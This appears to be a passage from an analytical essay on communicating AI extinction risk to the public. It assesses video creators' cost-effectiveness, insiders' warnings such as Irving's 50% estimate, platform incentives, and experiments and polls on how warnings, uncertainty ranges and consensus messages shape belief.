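|---|---|---|
| Minutes watched | 31.6 million | 4.15 million |
| Cost | $1 million | $26,000 |
| Minutes per dollar | 32 | 160 |
| Combined quality rating | 12 | 0.1 |
| Adjusted minutes per dollar | 379 | 16 |
| Adjusted minutes per dollar, using Trazzi's rating of his own clips (about 1) | 379 | About 160 |

Before any adjustment, a dollar bought five times as much attention for Trazzi's TikTok clips as for Miles's videos. After the adjustment, Miles's videos were about 24 times as cost-effective as the clips. If Trazzi rated his own clips fairly, Miles's videos were still more cost-effective, but by a factor of less than 2.5.

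Trazzi and Abramovitch also disagreed about the inputs. The figure for Trazzi's clips in the original post was only 18 minutes per dollar, because Abramovitch had estimated the watch time from view counts and come out far too low. Trazzi first put the figure at 389, counting only the four weeks the grant had paid for. Abramovitch insisted on including the earlier unpaid weeks, which brought it down to 160.

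Miles's rating was high mainly because of his audience. Abramovitch had asked about 50 people, most of them at a San Francisco venue and a social event, which AI safety creators they watched. Everyone named Miles first, and three said they worked in the field because of him. This is good evidence that Miles influences potential researchers, but much weaker evidence about how to inform the public, most of whom can vote even though they will never work on AI.

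Trazzi's clips were rated low largely because Abramovitch and Chen scored their fidelity at 0.1. Abramovitch thought excerpts from other people's podcasts conveyed a message poorly. Trazzi answered that his most-watched clips ran two to four minutes and were often crisper than an average minute of podcast. He first rated their fidelity at 0.9, then halved it after Nanda objected that most TikTok users are scrolling idly and don't properly engage.

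A few days later Trazzi made a more basic objection, that videos with different aims shouldn't be measured on one scale. A short clip may introduce people to AI risk, a longer video may persuade them to do something about it, and a technical podcast may inform people who already work in the field. His example was a video by the channel Siliconversations that urged viewers to email their political representatives. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one for every 40 views. Trazzi believed a much more expensive animation with 1.4 million views had produced far fewer emails. Siliconversations would have ranked first by emails sent, but it wasn't on the list.

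He suggested comparing creators only with others doing the same job, and counting actions per view where action was the goal. The objection seems right, though counting actions would be unfair to introductory videos, whose effects may take years to appear. A donor with limited money also has to choose between creators who do different jobs. To use the formula, the donor must at least write down how much each audience and message is worth, and Abramovitch invited people to replace his ratings with their own.

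None of the three ratings measures whether a video is true, which is a bigger omission for anyone who cares what the public learns. A vivid clip that turns "10% if we race ahead" into "10%" could lose few points for fidelity and none for matching the rater's values. A careful clip of Yann LeCun explaining why he doubts extinction would score poorly with someone who wants to spread concern, and a call to speed up AI would get a negative score. Sceptics using the same formula could reverse the ranking. None of the speakers Trazzi named in his proposal is a prominent sceptic of extinction risk, so people who relied on his account for news about AI probably heard little of the sceptics' case.

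Estimates of viewing time can also lose their qualifications. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators*, a pitch for a three-month, 20-person programme, opens by stating that each dollar yields about 120 viewer minutes. It presents this as remarkably efficient, without adjusting for who is watching or how much they take in.

### Palisade's interviews and Irving's coin flip

In late September 2026, the non-profit Palisade Research published video interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Palisade wanted them to speak directly to the public, beyond the "echo chamber of social media". The interviewees said their fears were sincere and not a form of marketing.

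Palisade had filmed 22 interviews and released 12 when SMARTmania described the project. It had found participants through its own contacts, and it acknowledges on its website that those who agreed were mainly people with something to say and that safety teams were over-represented. Only one of the 12, Jeffrey Ladish, had worked at Anthropic. Palisade also says it broadly agrees with Jacob Coxon's warning.

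The interviews are therefore good evidence that some insiders are seriously worried, and they show who those people are and how they reason, but not how common the worry is inside the companies. AI Impacts, despite the problems with non-response in its surveys, at least invited researchers without regard to their opinions. It would also help to know how Palisade chose which 12 interviews to release first, because the other ten people may have been calmer or more frightened, or their interviews may have been harder to edit.

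Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind said people should definitely be suspicious of what she says because the lab pays her, according to Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*. Her salary could bias her in either direction, since a lab may gain from seeming powerful and from seeming safe.

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute who had also worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, said that the probability of human extinction was about that of a coin flip. In the Italian coverage, Punto Informatico called this the remark that made the most noise, and opened its article with an imaginary airline captain announcing that the odds of arriving were about even. It wrote that Nanda seemed almost an optimist beside Irving. Nanda had told Palisade that the chance of extinction was at least 10%, a figure he called "ridiculously high".

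A few days later, Irving (2026) explained the number at length in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay for Time. He wrote that there was "about a 50% chance we all die" because of AI smarter than humans, and that what people did over the next two to ten years would determine the outcome. He used the figure to highlight that the most fundamental debates about AI's future were unresolved, not as a precise estimate. He didn't expect anyone to resolve those debates in time to change course, and he wanted an immediate pause in AI development.

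The essay partly answers the complaint that Irving had given no time horizon. His two to ten years are the period in which people can still affect the result. A reader could easily mistake that period for the time left before the deaths, which could come later.

The next day, *OpenAI safety leader quits amid further expert warning* (Milmo, 2026) quoted "50% chance we all die" in its headline and attributed the danger simply to AI. The headline left out "smarter-than-human", the estimate's lack of precision and the claim that people's choices would decide the outcome. It also reported that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and said the company's culture was "broken", had resigned. Robinson's complaint about how one company works looks like a second prediction of death when it appears next to Irving's number.

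Irving's coin flip also sounds the same as Christiano's in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), but Christiano's assumed a race without precautions. Irving's is considerably more pessimistic because it was an overall estimate that already allowed for the chance that people would act sensibly.

Irving writes that the odds of survival depend on AI's abilities, its motivations and human actions. Unresolved debates about these factors don't by themselves imply a 50% chance of extinction. Suppose extinction requires an AI that is able to kill everyone, is inclined to do it and meets no effective resistance. If these conditions were independent and each had a 50% chance, the chance of all three would be 0.5³, or 12.5%. To reach 50%, each would have to be about 79% likely. Irving must therefore think that some of the conditions are likely to be met, or that they are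 closely linked, so that an AI able to kill everyone would probably also be one that nobody could stop. A viewer would need to hear those views to agree or disagree with him, and the phrase "coin flip" leaves them out.

### What the platforms reward

There is little direct evidence on whether social platforms favor confident, frightening statements about AI risk over careful ones, though many people reasonably suspect it. TikTok hasn't published the details of its ranking system. Outside analyses indicate that TikTok is more likely to recommend a video that gets likes, comments and shares, and a frightening claim may well attract more of these. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers found that misinformation on TikTok got fewer views than accurate videos but engaged its viewers more. That finding concerns false claims, however, and an alarming statement about AI may be sincere and well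 argued.

Most research on science videos has not tested whether a scary version of a message does better than a calm one. Cristobal and colleagues cite two studies that measured other things. In one, of 150 neuroscience videos from a single TikTok account, shorter videos lost fewer viewers and summaries of research did better than advice. In the other, a geoscience account's videos generally got more views on TikTok than on YouTube or Instagram.

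Trazzi's figures don't fit the simplest version of the suspicion. A clip of Yudkowsky saying that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence got 68,000 views, while one about AI taking people's jobs got 300,000 and one of Altman's remarks on private conversations got 600,000. These are only a few clips, with different speakers, lengths and dates, so they can't settle the matter. But they fit what experienced science communicators told Cristobal and colleagues, who interviewed eight people about how they make videos. The communicators looked for material that affected viewers' daily lives or was already in the news. Losing a job is easier to picture than losing control of a superintelligence, and it may feel more relevant.

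Six of Trazzi's ten most successful TikTok videos lasted more than a minute, and he found that takes of 10 to 20 seconds hardly spread. A two-minute clip has room for about 300 words, many times more than a complete answer about risk needs. But in the statistics Trazzi published for the Schmidt clip, only 18% of viewers were still watching at the halfway point. At that rate, if a speaker gives a number at the start and the condition it depends on in the second half, more than four in five viewers would miss the condition even though the editor cut nothing.

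Creators respond to this by putting their strongest material first. One person interviewed by Cristobal and colleagues said that viewers decide within two seconds whether to keep watching. That was a judgement from experience, but it influences how creators write scripts whether or not it is exactly right. They open with a question or a surprising fact, then explain it to the viewers who are still watching.

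A speaker can say about five words in two seconds, such as "There's a fifty percent chance" or "If AI companies keep racing". The first is probably the better hook because it makes people wonder what might happen. A creator could test this by posting the same answer with each opening and comparing how many viewers stay to hear the rest of the sentence.

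## What viewers and readers take away: the experiments

A creator can see how many people watched a warning about AI, but not what they believed afterwards. Researchers study this by showing people a message and then asking them questions about it. The best studies include a control group that answers the same questions without seeing the message, because answers can change for other reasons. For example, someone who has just watched a video about human extinction may guess what the researcher expects to hear and give that answer, and people who are asked for a probability twice often give two different numbers.

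### How far a warning moves people

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to reduce threats to human survival, ran an early study in December 2022. Otto (2023), in *Paper Summary*, reports that 500 American and Dutch adults each saw one of ten articles or videos, including a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's fears and a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie. Before and after seeing it, they ranked events that could cause human extinction in the next century and estimated the chance that AI would do so. On average, 40% of them added AI to their list or ranked it higher afterwards, with a range of 26% to 64% across the items. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had a larger effect than articles.

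The Observatory didn't use a control group or check how long the effect lasted. The scoring also inflated the 40% figure, because it counted every rise but treated a fall as no effect, so random changes could only add to the total. The change in the average doesn't have this problem. The participants came from Prolific, a site that pays people to take surveys. A commenter, Peter Wildeford, warned that its users are unusually liberal and educated.

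Existential Risk Observatory's April 2023 follow-up, *AI x risk in the news*, tested seven more items on 350 Americans. Before seeing the items, 12.3% named AI as a possible cause of extinction, compared with 6.9% in December. The Observatory called this "a growth of 178 percent", but 12.3 is 178% of 6.9, so the growth was 78%. ChatGPT's success probably explains much of the increase. The two groups also differed, since the first included Dutch participants.

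The Observatory concluded that trusted outlets persuade people more. After reading an Economist article, 52% of readers added AI to their list or moved it up, compared with about 30% for two Fox News items. But the outlets ran different stories, and two articles in the same magazine, Time, had very different effects. One by Eliezer Yudkowsky raised readers' average estimate of the chance of extinction by 11 percentage points, while one by Barten and Yampolskiy raised it by about 4.

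Longer articles also tended to have larger effects, while the pattern for videos was weak. This is the closest any of these AI studies comes to testing the effect of shortening, but it is still far from a direct test because long and short articles differ in much more than length. A direct test would show one group Paul Christiano's full podcast answer and another group only the sentence containing "50/50", then ask both groups what he thinks.

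Better evidence on tone comes from a randomised experiment with 1,200 Americans, part of a master's dissertation at Oxford, which Johanna describes in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x risk*. One group read a frightening article about AI risk, another read a hopeful one about efforts to reduce it, a third read a mixture of the two, and a fourth served as the control. The frightening article raised perceived risk the most, with 9% of its readers choosing the top of a seven-point scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Its effect would probably have been larger if readers had not found it less credible than the other articles.

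All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one had the highest average, but the differences between the three were not statistically significant, so chance could easily explain them. An automatically generated summary below the post left this out and stated that a more hopeful appeal "creates greater support for AI regulation". Support for a six-month pause in AI development rose most among people who read the frightening article. Johanna urged caution about all these results because she had tested many things without firm hypotheses. Otto added that, with only one article for each tone, something other than tone could explain the differences.

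A much longer warning had a modest average effect on an audience that was already worried. At the Harvard event in March 2026, Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes, discussed his argument with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 and then took questions. Kestin raised counterarguments, such as that language models may be better able to understand human values because they learn from human writing. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares report that the median estimate rose from 50% to 70% and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9% among the 89 people who answered both surveys, about half of those present.

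The difference comes mainly from the answer format. Participants chose one of seven ranges, and the two medians are the midpoints of "40–60%" and "60–80%", so a person who moved from 59% to 61% would have gone up a range. The headline "Talk raises audience's estimate of AI catastrophe by 20 points" would describe the median fairly, but 54 of the 89 participants did not change their answer, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

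Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Of the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it, though two people are too few to show a trend. The newcomers' confidence also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people really had updated their beliefs. They may be right, but a persuasive speaker can make listeners more confident whether or not the argument is sound. The event also had no control group, the audience had chosen to attend, and some may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker.

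One informal test suggests that such effects depend heavily on whether people also hear counterarguments. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports four polls in which about 570 Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read an argument and answered again. In the first poll, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only seven raised them. In the main poll of 500 people, which had no counterarguments, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and the average rose by about 1.3 points.

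The Harvard audience also heard counterarguments, but Soares was there to answer them. In the AI Impacts poll, the counterarguments came last and nobody answered them, which may be why they had such a strong effect. If so, an editor who decides whether the worried expert or the sceptic speaks last has more influence than viewers realise. This is a guess worth testing, since the first poll had only 40 participants.

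AI Impacts also included a fake argument. Like the others, it was introduced as a way AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, and two of the genuine arguments did less than the fake one to raise their estimates. This should make people wary of studies that only record reactions. In a pilot by Wilson, for example, 52% of participants became moderately or much more concerned after reading a three-minute article on superintelligence. The pilot had no comparison article, so it is hard to tell how much of that increase was due to what they read.

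### Do extinction stories crowd out other worries?

Emily Bender and other critics argue that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three randomised experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans, between February and June 2024. One group read five headlines with short lead texts about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that only the content would differ.

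The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The evidence was weaker for a similar question with a ten-point scale. The wording was also ambiguous, because participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. A person can be nearly certain that AI will become capable of killing everyone and still think it probably won't do so. Hoes and Gilardi noticed that this question mixed different things, so they asked about likelihood and impact separately in the later experiments.

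The experiments showed no consistent sign of distraction. In the second experiment, people who read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. The phrase "do not distract" in the title is therefore stronger than the results justify, because they rule out a large effect on readers better than a small one. All groups, including those who had just read about extinction, rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

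The result answers only part of the critics' objection. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as if it were human, points out that extinction stories could still influence funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

### "Likely" and "unlikely" in climate reports

Most research on how people understand words for probability uses examples from fields other than AI, especially climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) officially defines such words by probability. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists "likely" as at least 66%, "very likely" as at least 90% and "virtually certain" as at least 99%.

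Most readers don't understand the terms that way. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues tested them in 2014 with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27% of about 10,000 people interpreted the terms as the IPCC intended, and this rose to 40% when people also saw the numbers.

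The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* notes, in its review of Budescu's studies, that readers underestimated high probabilities and overestimated low ones. If readers do the same with AI, describing probabilities in words will make experts seem to agree more than they do. For example, a sceptic might call catastrophe "very unlikely", meaning 1%, and a pessimist might call it "very likely", meaning 95%. The audience might take these to mean something like 15% and 75%, so the sceptic would frighten people more than intended and the pessimist would frighten them less.

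Because most AI researchers' estimates of catastrophe are low, replacing the numbers with words would more often exaggerate the risk than understate it. This is only an inference from climate research, and people may interpret the words differently when the subject is human extinction. *Verbal probabilities* cites evidence that interpretations vary with how severe or memorable the consequences are.

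Budescu (2016) advised IPCC authors to print a range beside the probability word, as in "Likely (65%–75%)", and to narrow it when the evidence allowed. An AI researcher could similarly say "unlikely, perhaps 5%", which takes about two seconds and gives an editor less reason to guess. But the IPCC has models and measurements to support its ranges, and a similar format could make an AI researcher's personal judgement seem better founded than it is.

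### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Experts might leave out their doubts because they fear that audiences will stop believing them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, found that whether audiences lose trust depends on how the expert expresses the doubt. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text with one statistic, about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming since 1880. Some saw only the number, some also saw a range, and others read that there was some uncertainty and the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". The ratings below are averages for all three subjects on seven-point scales.

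| What people saw | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number only | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number with a range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number with a general statement of uncertainty | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made people see the number as uncertain, with little or no loss of trust. The general statement reduced trust in the number by one point and trust in the writers by about a third of a point, though the second drop did not appear in every later experiment. Adding only the word "estimated" had no effect, apparently because people didn't take it as a sign of uncertainty.

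Van der Bles and colleagues then ran a test on the BBC News website in October 2019. Readers saw one of three versions of a real article about unemployment, which gave the rate as 3.9%, "an estimated 3.9%", or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)", and 1,531 of them answered questions about it. Readers who saw the range thought the figure slightly less certain, but they did not trust the figure, the statisticians or the journalist any less. This is good evidence that a news item can include a range without losing its readers' trust. The BBC test did not include the general statement of uncertainty that had reduced trust in the laboratory.

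In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested a forecast of Covid-19 deaths, which is closer to a prediction of AI catastrophe than a measured unemployment figure is. In May 2020, some of their 2,309 British participants read that about 591 people a day were expected to die in the coming week, with or without a range of 371 to 1,081. The range did not significantly reduce trust in the number or in the people who produced it. A general statement of uncertainty reduced trust in the number but not in its source. In a larger study of 10,519 people in 12 countries, a range around a current Covid-19 statistic did reduce trust in the number, but only by 0.15 points out of seven.

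Geoffrey Hinton's Newsnight caveat, that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", resembles the kind of statement that reduced trust the most in these experiments. Viewers who heard it may have trusted his 10% less than if they had heard the number alone. That would be a reasonable reaction, since the number is uncertain. Van der Bles and colleagues make a similar point about their participants. Saying "anywhere from 1% to 30%" might have been more convincing, but it would have suggested that Hinton knew the limits.

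Audiences may also not notice how wide a range is. When van der Bles and colleagues doubled or halved the range around the unemployment figure, people did not see the number as more or less uncertain. The original range extended only about 5% either side of the estimate. None of these experiments tested a range nearly as wide as the 0% to 70% that covers most AI researchers' answers, and it is unclear whether readers would find such a range informative or take it to mean that the experts have no idea.

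### Why the climate consensus message may not work for AI

Climate campaigners often tell people that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 10,527 people to read this message, the same message with the added statement that 88% of experts consider climate change a crisis, or an unrelated control message.

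The 97% message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, enough to put the average reader above about 68% of the control group. It raised their own belief in climate change much less, by at most 0.10 standard deviations, which would put the average reader above about 54% of the control group. It had little or no effect on worry and no direct effect on support for public action. The longer message worked equally well. Both messages had a larger effect on people who had underestimated the agreement or hadn't heard the message before, and neither polarised people by political views. The samples were not representative, as 68% of participants had a university degree and only nine participants were from Lebanon.

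Numbers also seem to matter. In *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement*, Myers, Maibach and colleagues (2015) reported experiments in which American adults gave higher estimates of the agreement after reading statements with numbers than after reading statements without them. Someone worried about AI would understandably want a similar message, and "half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe" looks like one.

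But the 97% is the share of scientists who accept a fact, while the "half" is the share of people whose guesses are above a threshold that somebody else chose. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, that share would have been about a quarter if the threshold had been 25%. A listener used to climate messages might also think the other half see no danger, when many of them gave answers such as 5%.

The public's starting point also differs between climate and AI. The climate message works by correcting an underestimate. Većkalov and colleagues cite surveys in which people put scientific agreement at 65% in Britain and 71% in Ireland, when the true figure is 97% or more. There is less sign that people underestimate how worried AI researchers are, and the public may be more worried than the researchers. In the AI Impacts poll of the public, the median estimate of catastrophe was 11% and the mean was 24%,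 both higher than the researchers' own figures in 2023 and 2024. Telling people accurately what researchers think could therefore reassure them.

The same poll provides a hint of this. Of the eleven arguments, the one from expert opinion did the worst at raising people's estimates. It told participants that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on extinction. A commenter suggested that people had moved their own numbers towards 5%, which is plausible because many of them had started higher. Quoting a researcher's 5% to alarm the public will probably reassure some listeners instead.

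A consensus message about AI would have to state something researchers agree on. Field found that more than three-quarters of his respondents thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though they were divided on whether people overstate those risks. A message that would fit this result is "Most AI researchers think this risk deserves attention, but they disagree about how big it is", which takes about seven seconds to say. However, Field received only 111 replies, and three-quarters may sound unimpressive beside 97%.

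### Jobs and children, or extinction?

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue that campaigners should talk less about extinction and more about harms people can picture in their own lives. They want strong rules against catastrophic risks, but doubt that warnings about those risks will produce a public movement to demand them. In their view, people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unconnected to their own experience. They also point out that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed low after the 2023 statement on extinction, while news of teenagers' suicides after conversations with chatbots produced a much larger rise in searches.

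To test their advice, they surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 using maximum difference scaling. The survey contained 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions, each showing four random messages and asking which was most and which was least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. Adults aged 18 to 24 rated existential risk higher than other age groups did, but even among them it ranked only fourth of the six themes.

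This method ranks messages well but doesn't measure how well any of them works. It would produce a ranking of themes whether all 18 messages would persuade many people to sign a petition or none would. Participants were also predicting their own behaviour, and saying you would contact a politician is easier than doing it. With three messages per theme, one badly written message can also have a large effect on a theme's result. Trippenbach and colleagues found that one message about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme.

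The experiments give their advice some support. Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated present harms as more likely than extinction whatever they had just read. The most effective arguments in the AI Impacts poll were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, rather than AI as a new species. Michaël Trazzi's clip about jobs also had a much larger audience than his clip of Yudkowsky.

The experiments give less support to the psychological explanation. If people dismiss warnings to defend themselves against thoughts of death, a frightening article should fail to persuade them, or even backfire. In Johanna's experiment, the frightening article raised both perceived risk and support for a pause more than the hopeful one did. The Existential Risk Observatory's participants also took the warnings seriously, including Yudkowsky's blunt essay. But these people had agreed to read or watch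 something for a survey, and might otherwise have scrolled past it. The barrier may therefore be getting people's attention rather than convincing them. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of these psychological effects for AI.

Worrying about jobs also doesn't necessarily lead people to demand safer AI. In focus groups run by Trippenbach and colleagues, people worried about employment but rarely connected it to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The researchers hope that campaigns about everyday harms will lead to independent audits, safety tests before release and rules on liability, all of which could also help with catastrophic risks. They concede that governments might stop at something narrower, such as age limits for chatbots. Age limits would protect children but wouldn't stop an AI from escaping human control.

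Hoes and Gilardi's results also suggest that a campaign can mention extinction alongside jobs or bias without making people care less about those problems. Mentioning both would be more candid, too. A campaigner who talks about jobs mainly to get rules against extinction doesn't tell the public the reason for the campaign, and a journalist may well find out and report it.

### Belief and priority in the polls

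Polls suggest that many people already think AI could destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would do so. Public First polled 2,064 American adults for POLITICO from 13 to 15 September 2026, the week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In that poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would someday destroy humanity, with 17% calling it almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate.

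SmarterArticles concludes that the September news raised the numbers, but the two polls can't show this because they asked different questions. A person who puts the risk at 5% could reasonably call it "moderate" without thinking that the destruction of humanity is "somewhat likely". Without the people who answered "moderate", the September figure would be 37%, well below the October one. A pollster would have to ask the same question before and after the news to measure its effect.

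People who choose "somewhat likely" also probably don't have a high probability in mind. On the IPCC's scale, "likely" means at least 66%. Yet half of the Americans in the AI Impacts poll put the chance of catastrophe at 11% or less, even though the poll's question also covered disempowerment and assumed that humanity would build very advanced AI. The samples differ, but the gap is so large that the answer format probably explains some of it. Even among numerical formats, AI Impacts found that people gave much lower estimates when they chose from buttons that included "less than 1%" than when they typed a number or moved a slider.

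People also readily agree that the danger should be a priority when they don't have to weigh it against other priorities. In a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the one-sentence statement on extinction. Among 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024, only about 40% did. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports both figures, along with 93% agreement among the event's audience before Soares spoke.

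People who agree with warnings about AI may still rank other problems above it. In June 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues' organisation, the Seismic Foundation, surveyed about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents considered AI less important than several other problems, including war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The survey came more than a year before the warnings of September 2026, so the ranking may have changed.

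In a more recent survey, in March 2026, Gallup asked Americans how much they worried about 16 national problems. Healthcare came top, with 61% worrying a great deal. AI wasn't on the list, and participants could only rate the problems they were given, but SmarterArticles treats its absence as a sign that people don't mention AI as a concern and that it is still a low priority. Pew did ask about AI, and found that the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about it rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% by mid-2026.

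The ranking may be low because people don't expect AI to hurt them personally. In a Clearer Thinking study of American attitudes, with data from October 2025, participants were more concerned about AI's effects on society than about its effects on their own lives. Extinction would affect both, which suggests that most people were thinking of something else when they said they were concerned.

Few people have acted on their fears in public. About 300 joined a march in London in February 2026 that its organisers called the largest protest yet about AI safety. The fears in the polls may still be sincere, because someone can believe in a danger and see no way to reduce it. In the September poll, 48% of Americans wanted a pause in AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. This doesn't show whether the 48% would change their vote to get a pause, which probably matters more to a politician.
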